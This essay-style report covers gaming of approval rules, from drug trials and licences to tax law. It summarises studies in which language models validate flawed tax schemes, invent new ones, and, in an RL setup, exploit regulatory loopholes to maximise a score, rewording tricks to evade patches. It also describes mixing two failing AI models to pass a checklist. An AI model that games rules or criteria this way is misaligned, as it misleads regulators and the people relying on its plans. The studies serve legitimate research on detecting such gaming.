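Under the original rule, both applicants score 1, though the one without the tool has done two and a half times as much real work. Raising the pass mark to 2.5 restores the tool user's effort but raises the other applicant's costs more than sixfold. A small firm that can't afford the software would suffer first. Giving gaming half weight, so that the score is e + g/2, restores the tool user's effort at far less cost to both.

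Frankel and Kartik also recommend putting less weight on data that applicants can manipulate. In their example, quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. An approver who takes scores at face value uses a weight of 1. If the approver keeps refitting the rule to the data that applicants produce in response, the weight settles at about 0.68. The most accurate weight is lower, at about 0.59. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces gaming noticeably, while the loss from underusing the scores is tiny at first.

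On these numbers, the average squared error is 1 when the approver takes scores at face value, which is no better than ignoring them. It falls to 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 at the best weight, 0.59. Most of the gain here comes from accounting for the gaming at all, though Frankel and Kartik show that the final move to the best weight can matter much more in other cases. The best weight is also hard to stick to, because once applicants have adapted to it, the data will seem to justify 0.74, and an approver who switches to that weight will bring the gaming back.

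Their approver makes graded decisions, such as how much to lend, while a permit is usually all or nothing. The nearest equivalent for a permit is to give easily gamed items less weight in the pass mark, as in the last row of the table. That requires knowing which items are easily gamed, which raises the causal problem again.

A higher bar can lead more applicants to improve if gaming can raise a score only so far. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that gaming is easier than improvement but tends to raise the score by less. Suppose cheating can add at most 10 points to an exam score and studying can add 30. A student on 55 can pass by cheating if the pass mark is 60, but has to study if it is 70. They find that a firm which anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold, which leads more unqualified applicants to improve. The firm still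 lets qualified applicants with low scores game their way in, because it wants to accept them. The result depends on gaming not raising scores enough to meet the stricter threshold, and a good enough approval model might help applicants gain more from gaming.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the rewards for a high score grow, the score reveals more about applicants' ability to game it and less about what they would have done anyway. Sharing the scores with a new audience can have the same effect. If banks began to set mortgage rates by a building's energy score, builders would have more reason to game it, and the score could become less useful to the permit office that introduced it.

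However, gaming ability can be useful to know about. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) tested the theory on the ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam. The exam began as a measure of school quality, with little at stake for the pupils. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, in different years in different states. The researchers could therefore compare pupils who took the exam at low stakes with similar pupils who took it at high stakes.

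The higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by about 10%, mostly because private-school pupils did better. Their gains were especially large at schools with a curriculum built around exam preparation. The scores also became more informative. Their correlation with staying in college and graduating rose by 10 to 30%, depending on the measure. The private-school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, most of all in those that best predicted how students did at college.

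Preparation may have taught these pupils something useful, or it may have revealed who was willing to work hard. Reyes and colleagues think that "gaming ability", as economists call it, can include such qualities. Their result probably applies best to criteria that are hard to meet without improving what they are meant to measure. A pupil who crams for a broad exam has to learn a good deal of mathematics, whereas a drug company can pay someone else to write a better application, and the quality of the writing reveals little about the drug.

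### A simulation of machine-readable rules

The models so far assume that applicants calculate their best response. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that find it by trial and error. Some governments want to publish regulations in a form that software can read, and the simulation tests whether this would also help firms find the limits of what is legal. Each simulated market has 80 firms, which repeatedly choose among seven strategies, from expensive overcompliance to openly breaking the rules. The firms learn from their own profits through a simple form of reinforcement learning, and they copy successful competitors.

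He compared vague rules with four versions of machine-readable rules, running each set-up 30 times for 240 periods. The figures below are averages over the last 30% of each run. "Just inside the limit" means legal, but within a narrow band below the maximum risk the rule allows. Harm is in the simulation's own units.

| Set-up | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers | Rate of rule-breaking |
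|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules that never change | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Machine-readable rules that never change | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Machine-readable, regulator adjusts limit and audits | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Machine-readable, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Machine-readable, regulator adjusts and adds randomised audits and outcome checks | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

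Machine-readable rules moved firms closer to the limit and increased harm. The rise in harm is the more worrying result, because staying just inside a limit is legal and can be harmless. The regulator's simulated monitoring data exaggerated the movement. They showed the share of firms near the limit rising from 0.281 to 0.403, partly because the clearer rules also made measurement more precise.

Adjusting the limit and the audit rate lowered harm a little but did not reliably move firms away from the limit. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it constantly changed the rules. The design that reduced harm the most randomised part of the auditing and checked outcomes using a noisy, partly delayed measure of the harm itself. It brought harm almost back to the level under vague rules.

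He then removed one component at a time, using a smaller set of 12 runs per design. Harm was 0.177 with both components, 0.179 without the randomisation and 0.197 without the outcome checks. Extra audits alone left it at 0.196. Nearly all the reduction in harm therefore came from the outcome checks, presumably because a firm can't satisfy them just by staying inside the limit. The combined design used the same expected number of audits as before, but the regulator intervened more than twice as often, so a real agency would probably need more staff to run it. The design also didn't close the loopholes, and firms used them slightly more than under the unchanging machine-readable rules.

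He invented the costs, profits and harms of all seven strategies, so the simulation shows a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate any real industry. Besides making measurement more precise, machine-readable rules in the simulation let firms adjust faster and copy each other more, and change how much harm loopholes do. When He kept only the more precise measurement, the share of firms near the limit was 0.376 and harm was 0.179, close to the figures for vague rules. Most of the effect came from the other assumptions. Faster copying is at least plausible when one vendor sells the same approval model to a whole industry. He suggests testing the idea on real firms by checking whether they cluster near legal limits after a regulator digitises its rules.

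## Does a better forecast keep bad products out or bring more of them in?

In the models so far, the decision to apply is mostly fixed, but a forecast can change it. A company may drop a product if it learns that the product will probably fail, so the approver never has to catch it, but it may also apply with a product it knows is bad if the forecast gives that product a fair chance of passing. Which happens depends largely on what an application costs and what approval is worth.

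### When bluffing pays

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies an approver who sets a statistical test and an applicant who knows more about the product and decides whether to pay for the test. In the paper's example, a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones. Each company knows which kind of drug it has.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval brings a profit of $100 million before subtracting that cost. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, so a company testing one would earn $5 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. Companies with useless drugs therefore don't run trials, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion and the test is just as strict, the same company earns $50 million on average, or $40 million after paying for the trial, so it runs one. If there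 are 20 useless drugs for every good one, and good drugs pass 80% of the time, then for every 21 trials one useless drug and 0.8 good ones pass on average, and 56% of approved drugs are useless.

Let q be the chance that a useless product passes, R the profit from approval and C the cost of applying. Bluffing pays when qR > C, so the threshold for q is C/R. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) credits this threshold to a 2016 paper by Aleksey Tetenov. An approver can deter bluffing again by making the test stricter. At a profit of $1 billion, cutting q to 0.5% turns the $40 million gain back into a $5 million loss.

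An approval model can also bring more bad products in. It might help a company find the patients, comparison or endpoint most likely to make a useless drug look good. Trial results that cluster just past the significance threshold would be one sign of this. Suppose such tuning raises q, the chance that a useless drug is approved, from 5% to 12%, and approval is worth $100 million. A company that knowingly puts forward a useless drug would then gain $2 million on average instead of losing $5 million, so applying becomes worthwhile. With 20 useless drugs for every good one, the share of approved drugs that are useless rises from zero to 75%.

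Applications for useless drugs start all at once when q passes 10%. Until then, the tuning does no visible harm because nobody with a useless drug applies. Real companies have different costs and profits, so they would start applying at different times, but an approver could still see years of good results before a modest improvement in the software brought in many bad applications.

Software that makes applying cheaper has a similar effect, since it lowers C. If the trial cost $4 million instead of $10 million, a useless drug with a 5% chance of a $100 million profit would be worth testing. A language model can write a letter to an insurer in seconds, so C is close to zero and almost any chance of success makes the letter worth sending.

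### When a forecast of failure helps

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know before the final trial whether a drug works. A better forecast could save them from expensive failures.

Shi and colleagues model applicants who have only a belief about whether their product works. With the trial above and a profit of $100 million, a company will go ahead if it thinks its drug has less than about a 93% chance of being useless. At that level, the average return is 0.933 × $5 million + 0.067 × $80 million, or $10 million, which just covers the trial. The approver can therefore infer something about a company's private opinion from its decision to apply. Because companies with worse odds stay out, at most 47% of approved drugs can be useless if companies' beliefs are accurate, however bad the pool of candidates is.

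The next table applies this to 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. The imperfect forecast flags 80% of the drugs that don't work and 20% of those that do. Flagged drugs would return only about $7 million each on average, so companies drop them.

| Profit if approved | Useless drug's chance of passing | What companies know | Trials | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs approved | Approval validity |
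|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Only that 10% of drugs work | 1,000 | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| $100 million | 5% | An imperfect forecast | 260 | 9 | 64 | 88% |
| $100 million | 5% | Exactly which drugs work | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| $100 million | 12% | Exactly which drugs work | 1,000 | 108 | 80 | 43% |
| $1 billion | 5% | Exactly which drugs work | 1,000 | 45 | 80 | 64% |

At a profit of $100 million and a 5% chance of passing, even the imperfect forecast prevents 740 trials and raises validity from 64% to 88%, though it also keeps 16 good drugs from patients. In the last two rows, companies ignore even a perfect forecast because a drug they know to be useless is still worth testing. Better knowledge of quality keeps bad products out only where companies would lose money by testing products they know are bad.

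The same software might warn a company that its drug probably doesn't work and also show it how to raise the chance of approval anyway. These results are about applicants who maximise profit, and they don't show how real companies have used such forecasts. Companies also have reasons, not included in the table, to drop bad drugs. Shi and colleagues find that cautious companies, which dislike a large loss more than they like an equal gain, need more confidence in a drug before they apply.

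### How close is the FDA to the line?

Bates and colleagues estimate what a company would gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules. They assume a low total cost of $50 million for the final trials because a bluffer would choose cheap ones. The last column is the profit at which bluffing breaks even, C/q.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Average result at $1 billion profit | At $10 billion | At $100 billion | Break-even profit |
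|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | about $1 billion |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters bluffing except for the most lucrative drugs. The loosest version is less strict than the FDA's usual standard, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a significant result and one without.

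The two-trial rule is also more vulnerable to tuning than it looks. A placebo has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial. If tuning raised that to 6%, the same proportional increase as from 5% to 12%, the chance of passing both would rise almost sixfold, to 0.36%. The break-even profit would then fall from $80 billion to about $14 billion.

These calculations leave out several factors that make bluffing less attractive. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and the company's reputation may suffer. A penalty for drugs that later prove useless would also lower R. But Bates and colleagues point to a "seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates" that companies could bring back if the standard fell far enough.

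*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also lets the company choose the size of its trial. A company with an ineffective product always picks the smallest trial allowed, since small trials are cheaper and more likely to give a lucky result. A company with a good product may pay for more patients, because the product's advantage shows more clearly in a larger sample. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is a critical significance threshold below which no company with an ineffective product applies. In their model, making the test stricter than that keeps out no more bad products, and it discourages makers of good products with small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases.

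Using rough public figures, Hossain and colleagues find that a threshold of 0.05 is about right for drugs with the median revenue in their class. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual standard would be stricter than necessary. But Bates and colleagues' trial cost of $50 million would put the threshold for the same drug at 0.01. The results differ mostly because Hossain and colleagues include research and development, with a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to start a project. A company with an abandoned drug has already spent most of that money, and will compare the possible profit only with the cost of the trial. The $50 million figure therefore seems better for judging the temptation to bluff at that stage.

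Hossain and colleagues also show how an approver can misread the effect of a looser test. Loosening the test may attract products that are only slightly better than existing ones, and these fail more often than the strong products that were already applying. The failure rate among good applicants can then rise even though fewer good products are lost overall. The approver can miss this improvement because it never sees the good products whose makers stayed away under the stricter test.

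### Licences that grow with the evidence

Approval is usually all or nothing, so a company that submits a product it knows is bad and gets lucky can sell to the whole market. Bates and colleagues propose instead a licence that caps the company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. They calculate the cap from an *e-value*, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines as a score calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, that the product is useless) is true.

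Suppose half of all patients recover on the existing treatment, and a company believes that 60% will recover on its new drug. The e-value starts at 1. Each patient who recovers multiplies it by 1.2, and each who doesn't multiplies it by 0.8. If the drug works only as well as the existing treatment, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the average e-value stays at 1 however many patients join the trial. If the drug is better, the e-value tends to grow.

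The licence is the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value. For a 100-patient trial that costs $10 million, it is $10 million times the e-value.

| Patients who recover | E-value | Maximum profit allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | $1.3 million |
| 60 | 7.5 | $75 million |
| 70 | 432 | $4.3 billion |

A useless drug can still do well in a trial by chance, but the average licence it earns is $10 million, which is what the trial cost. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) writes the applicant's average net gain as C(E − 1), where C is the trial's cost and E is the average e-value. For a useless product E is at most 1, so the gain is never positive, whatever the size of the market. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that any licence that makes it unprofitable to apply with a useless product must be an e-value multiplied by the cost.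 They show that an approver who doesn't know how many useless products will be submitted can guard against the worst case only with such licences, because if applying with a useless product is at all profitable, almost all the products submitted might be useless.

The company can propose the e-value before the trial, and the approver need only check that it averages no more than 1 for a useless product. If the trial costs $10 million, a company that expects a market worth $1 billion will do best by proposing a licence that lets it earn the full $1 billion if the drug passes a test that only 1% of useless drugs would pass, and nothing otherwise. The 1% is the cost of the trial divided by the profit, so with a market of $100 million the company would choose a 10% threshold. If the trial results follow a bell curve, a good drug that had an 80% chance of passing at 5% has about an 89% chance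 at 10%, but only 56% at 1%. The scheme therefore makes approval easier for drugs with small markets and harder for potential blockbusters, and the approver doesn't have to estimate the size of any market. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) develops a related idea, in which the approver offers a menu of tests at different costs to companies with different private beliefs about their products.

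However, the guarantee only protects against useless drugs that pass by luck, because Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant can't secretly influence the result. Suppose that passing the test that 5% of useless drugs pass earns a licence worth $200 million, or 20 times the cost of the trial. A company that tests a useless drug then breaks even on average. But if an approval model helps the company raise its chance of passing to 12%, the expected payoff is $24 million, and the company gains an average of $14 million after paying for the trial. An approver who knew the company had done this could remove the gain by cutting the licence's value to $83 million, but one who didn't know would be rewarding the practice.

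The scheme would also need powers that few approvers have. The FDA does not cap profits, and somebody would have to measure the profit on each drug and, once it reached the limit, stop sales or collect the excess. The approver would also need a reliable figure for the cost of the trial. Estimates for phase 3 trials range from a median of about $20 million in direct costs to averages above $250 million, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate. A company that reported $30 million for a $10 million trial would triple the profit its licence allows and make bluffing profitable again.

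The caps need not hurt companies with good drugs much, because e-values grow very fast with the number of patients. If 240 out of 400 patients recovered in the example above, the e-value would be over 3,000, and a company that spent $10 million on the trial would be allowed a profit of more than $30 billion. An approver that can't cap profits could still set the significance threshold at its own estimate of C/R.

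### Trials that can stop at any time

The licence above assumes one trial of a fixed size, but many trials now let researchers look at early results and decide whether to continue. This gives a bluffer another way to win approval, because a company that repeatedly checks an ordinary statistical test can stop as soon as its drug passes by luck. A better forecast of when to stop would make this problem worse.

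*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extends the licences to such trials. It uses an *e-process*, a running e-value whose average for a useless product stays at or below 1 under any rule for stopping. The multiplying scheme above is one example. A company may stop after a lucky streak, but it can't wait for one without also risking a run of failures, and no stopping rule lets it earn more on average from a useless drug than the entry cost.

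The approver can also release the licence in stages, which might suit a drug with conditional approval. A useless drug's e-value has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. For an entry cost of $10 million, the approver could allow $100 million in profit when the e-value first reaches 20 and a further $500 million when it first reaches 100. A useless drug would then earn at most $5 million on average from each milestone, or $10 million in all. The company keeps what it has earned even if later results are worse.

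Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once at the start and nothing for each further round of testing, which fits most drug trials poorly. Bates and colleagues' earlier version for multi-stage trials includes a cost for each stage, but the number of stages must be fixed in advance.

### Mixtures of failing products

So far the only question has been whether the product works, but many approvers use a checklist instead. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from a technical condition, licences can screen AI providers perfectly only if every mixture of failing products also fails. Perfect screening means that every provider that breaks the rule stays out and every provider that meets it finds applying worthwhile.

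Suppose an AI model must answer at least 75% of questions correctly in English and at least 75% in Spanish. Model A scores 100% in English and 60% in Spanish, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. If a company sends each question to A or B at random, the combined system scores 80% on average in both languages and passes, although neither model has improved.

If the licence depends on the answer to one randomly chosen question, its average value for the mixture is halfway between its values for A and B. The licence can be worth more than the entry fee for the mixture only if it is also worth more than the fee for A or B, which both fail the rule. The approver must therefore either let in a failing model or deter a company that meets the rule. A single pass mark for overall accuracy doesn't cause this problem, because mixing two models that score below 75% can't produce a score above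 75%. Checklists often cause it, because a product fails if it misses any one item, and two products can miss different items.

An approver that can put many questions to the same product is less constrained than this suggests, because it can estimate the English and Spanish scores separately and grant a licence only if both are high. The mixture would usually meet that standard, while A and B would not, but Singh and colleagues regard such a mixture as a way around the rule. In one of their simulations, a regulator banned three patterns of results and tested providers against each of them. A provider that drew equally from all three won a licence. When the regulator also banned every mixture of the three, the provider had no reason to apply.

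They tried the same approach on image classifiers that tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appear against water, so a carelessly trained model relies on the background. The regulator banned mixtures of such a model and random guessing. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, a model trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum, while the carelessly trained one never earned back its fee.

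Banning mixtures can also exclude honest applicants. In the language example, a single model that scores 80% in both languages would produce the same results as the mixture of A and B, so it would lose its licence too. The approver could instead set one pass mark for the average of the two scores, which satisfies the theorem. But model A would then pass with an average of 80%, and its Spanish-speaking users would get wrong answers 40% of the time.

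## What happens when AI searches tax law and other rules for the cheapest way to comply?

A drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, but American taxpayers work out their own tax, and their returns stand unless the IRS challenges them. The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns and normally has three years to ask for more tax. The approver is therefore the IRS, though a court can decide if the taxpayer disputes the bill. The criterion is the text of the law, and the target quality is a return that shows the tax the legislature meant to collect.

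People can use AI to lower their taxes without gaming the rules. Some homeowners pay too much because the local assessor has overvalued their house, and a successful appeal makes the bill more accurate. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which access to a chatbot raised the share of households that appealed their property tax without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households.

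*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) sorts ways of cutting tax by what would happen in court. A court would uphold *tax planning* and reject *tax avoidance*, while *tax evasion* typically involves fraud, such as lying to the IRS. Planning includes using a tax break as Congress intended, but also clever combinations of rules that Congress never thought of and a court would still accept. Such a combination is legal, but it is still gaming in the sense used here, because the taxpayer meets the criterion without paying the intended tax.

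### Safe from penalties and still wrong

American law generally adds a 20% penalty to a large underpayment of tax, but taxpayers whose position had enough legal support don't owe it, even if they turn out to be wrong. How much support they need depends on the situation.

| Standard | Rough chance of winning in court | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | No penalty if the taxpayer discloses the position to the IRS |
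| Substantial authority | About 40% | No penalty even without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Needed, along with other conditions, to avoid penalties on many tax shelters |

The first two percentages are tax lawyers' rules of thumb. A taxpayer can file a position that the adviser thinks has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, disclose it, and owe only the tax and interest if it fails. There is good reason for this leniency, because tax law is often unclear and people shouldn't be penalized for losing an honest argument.

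The legal support for a tax position has to exist. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) warns that a legal authority invented by a language model is "a substantive legal failure", not just a drafting error. In June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility published introductory guidelines on generative AI for tax professionals (Bramwell 2026, *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*). The guidelines call for due diligence on AI output (Gaetano 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*).

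Under the penalty rules, an adviser can't count a low chance of audit as legal support for a position, but a taxpayer can still consider it when deciding what to file. Suppose a position would save $1 million in tax and has a 25% chance of surviving in court. If the taxpayer doesn't disclose it, there is a 10% chance that the IRS will challenge it, and the penalty for losing is 20% of the tax. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.75 × $1.2 million, or $90,000, so the position is worth $910,000 on average. If disclosing it removes the penalty but raises the chance of a challenge to 60%, the position is worth $550,000 on average. The penalty would have to be 500% of the tax for the two choices to be worth the same.

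This is bluffing, and it is profitable for the same reason as testing a useless drug that has a huge market. The applicant's costs are mainly the adviser's fees, and software that finds usable positions cheaply would reduce them.

### Thirty-six known schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted about 1.7 million words in the US tax code, 11.4 million in the Treasury's regulations, and 51,230 decided federal tax cases. No person knows all of this material, and many tax schemes combine two or more provisions that nobody had thought to read together. Searching for such schemes therefore seems well suited to a computer.

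In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), the same three researchers later tested how well language models could do this. They collected 36 known American schemes. Twenty-nine came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, four from court decisions, two from the 2017 tax act, and one from an IRS news release. Public descriptions leave out the details that would make a scheme usable, so a tax lawyer spent at least nine hours reconstructing each one. The team gave all 36 to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping people design new schemes.

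For each scheme, they gave the models the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's situation and the steps of the scheme. They then asked whether it was *viable* that the scheme would achieve its goals, which corresponds to a reasonable basis, or whether it was *correct*. They also sabotaged a version of each scheme by replacing one step so that it would certainly fail. A competent tax lawyer would call none of the sabotaged schemes viable, let alone correct. The table shows how many of the 36 each model accepted when it had no expert analysis.

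| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scheme, viable | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Real scheme, correct | 26 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Sabotaged scheme, viable | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Sabotaged scheme, correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The models could tell the two legal standards apart, but they were far too willing to approve. Claude found a reasonable basis for 20 schemes that could not work. The zeros for o3, Claude and Gemini in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the researchers rewrote the sabotage until those three models stopped calling any of the schemes correct. At first the models had made the sabotaged schemes work by assuming facts they hadn't been given, and the rewrites ruled those assumptions out. The researchers didn't tune the sabotage against Llama, an older kind of model that doesn't reason at length before answering,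 and Llama still accepted 11 of the schemes.

High scores on the real schemes are also hard to interpret. Most of these schemes came from a list of transactions that the IRS considers abusive, and many would probably lose in court. A model that rated 31 of them correct may have accepted too many, although it judged them only by the passages it was given.

Filling gaps was about as hard for the models as judging. When the researchers removed one step from a scheme, the best models supplied an equivalent step only slightly more than half the time, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorized the schemes.

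The researchers also asked two models from 2024 to devise whole schemes from only the law, the taxpayer's situation and the goals. A tax lawyer graded the results from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the scheme worked under the law provided and made basic commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 for 11 of its 36 schemes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for seven. The task was easier than searching the tax code, because the models didn't have to find which provisions to combine.

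One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be entirely new, as the researchers found nothing like it in court decisions or IRS documents. It would have given the taxpayer most of a tax loss while other investors reported most of the matching gain. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) concludes that the scheme posed little danger to the Treasury, because it would probably lose in court and a taxpayer would likely have to report it to the IRS. The paper still calls it "a wake-up call". A scheme can satisfy the provisions it uses and still fail when a judge considers the rest of the law.

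These models aren't reliable enough to sort good schemes from bad without a lawyer. When newer models graded the generated schemes, the rank correlation with the lawyer's grades was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All these models are old by late 2026, and current ones would probably be better at both inventing schemes and checking them. But a tax scheme can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so checking may improve more slowly.

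Models also did poorly at finding flaws in legislation outside tax. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested six models on existing laws, on subjects such as food safety, privacy and citizenship, in which lawyers had planted serious but inconspicuous errors. In one case, a small change to a definition legalized conduct that a reader would expect to be illegal. The models reviewed the altered laws in the role of advisers to Australia's legislative drafters. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10% of the errors, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true score could have been close to zero. But only the planted errors counted as correct answers, so a model would have received no credit for finding a different, real flaw.

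### Schemes and audits that evolve together

A new tax scheme is useful only until auditors learn to recognize it. After the IRS acted against a tax shelter called BOSS, promoters brought out a variant, known as Son of BOSS, that the new audit checks missed. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), a study from MIT and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, simulated how schemes and audits change in response to each other.

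Their program, STEALTH, contains a small network of taxpayers and partnerships that trade assets under a simplified version of partnership tax law. A scheme is a sequence of trades. An auditor is a score sheet that gives points to suspicious events, such as a sale between two linked entities. The points must add up to 1, because auditors have limited time. Adding up the points for the events in a scheme gives its audit score, s, which stands for the chance of an audit. If the scheme creates an artificial tax loss of d, its fitness is

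d(1 − s).

A scheme that creates a $100 loss and has an audit score of 0.25 is therefore worth $75, and the auditor's fitness is -$75.

The program starts with 100 schemes and 100 score sheets, and tests each against half of the other group. It keeps the best performers, then mixes and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. In each of three experiments, Hemberg and colleagues ran the program 100 times, for 100 generations each time, to see whether it would find iBOB, a known scheme that artificially raises an asset's recorded cost so that a sale shows no taxable profit.

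When no item on the score sheets could detect iBOB, the program found it in 34% of runs. Once it appeared, it took over the population, and the chase ended because the auditors had nothing to adjust. When the score sheets did include an item for iBOB and covered every other way of creating a large loss, the auditors won immediately and stayed ahead. In the last experiment, every score sheet had to give one item zero points, and the chase never ended.

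To see why, suppose there are only two schemes, A and B, each worth $100, and auditors can watch for only one. While they watch for A, taxpayers earn nothing from it and $100 from B, so they move to B. The auditors follow, which makes A safe again. No choice is stable, because each side's best move depends on what the other is doing, and their interests are opposed. In the simulation, a new scheme spread very quickly and the auditors took longer to catch up, so taxpayers profited in the meantime.

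Hemberg and colleagues added the zero-point rule to produce lasting cycles, so the result doesn't prove that real tax systems cycle. It does show that lasting cycles in their model depend on whether auditors always have to leave something unwatched, as real auditors do. If auditors chose at random between A and B, neither scheme would be safe, because each would be worth $50 on average.

STEALTH could search only among trades that its designers had described in code. In *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) gave both roles to language models. One, the planner, proposed transactions that would reduce both tax and suspicion, and the other wrote patterns to detect them. Again the two sides cycled, and the planner consistently found iBOB and some variants that worked better than the known ones.

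### Seventy-two simulated rulebooks

In both simulations, the program was looking for ways to avoid tax. A model might also find loopholes without being asked, because it earns a higher score for a better result. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two are based on real rules with loopholes that were later closed. The researchers removed the fixes and checked whether a model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 set those invented systems in imaginary worlds.

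The model under training, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and a list of what earns or loses points. In a setting about air travel, for example, it earns points for reaching the destination as cheaply as possible. It then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into predefined actions, works out their consequences and scores the plan.

A plan gets no reward if it violates an existing *patch*, a rule written to close a loophole that an earlier plan exploited. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans in the same batch. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of plan that earn high rewards. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new patch. The model sees the patch in the next round and has to find a different plan.

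Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that used the same number of plans but didn't train the model. *Recall* is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and *precision* is the share of its strategies that matched a known loophole.

| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, imaginary worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
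| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolving a population of plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes with a precision of 90.85%. Four other open models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52%. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. Asking the trained model to criticise its own plans didn't help much either, because it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Models often refused when researchers directly asked them to find loopholes, but they almost never refused to maximise a score. A company could therefore get a loophole from its planning software without anyone there asking for one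 or noticing it.

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real settings. In the drug patent setting, the model found 64 distinct loopholes and collected 58 patches, but its best score came in round 12. Later plans often reworded the same basic trick to comply better with the patches. Many patches banned a particular version of a trick without addressing what made it profitable.

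However, in the last round no plans passed in four of the five settings. There may have been so many patches by then that the model could hardly write a valid plan. In a sense the regulator would have succeeded, but a real rulebook with dozens of extra prohibitions would also block people who were doing nothing wrong. The experiment didn't measure that effect.

The headline figures depend heavily on the judgement of a language model, Gemini, which simulated the consequences and decided whether a strategy matched a known loophole. In a check of 100 of these matches, Gemini agreed with the final human verdict on 93, but the two people who first labelled them agreed with each other on only 83. No court or agency saw the strategies, so 91% precision doesn't mean that 91% of them would work in reality. A plan can also match several loopholes by listing several tricks, and a single airline plan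 matched nine of the ten known fixes.

The model may also have memorized some of the answers. The historical loopholes came from public sources such as news reports and policy documents, so many of them were probably in its training data. In the drug-patent setting, the trained model's patches followed the order of the real reforms, starting with a change Congress made in 2003, then one the Supreme Court made in 2013, and then proposals Congress hasn't passed. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the search can anticipate reform, but I would also expect it from memorization, since all of those proposals were public.

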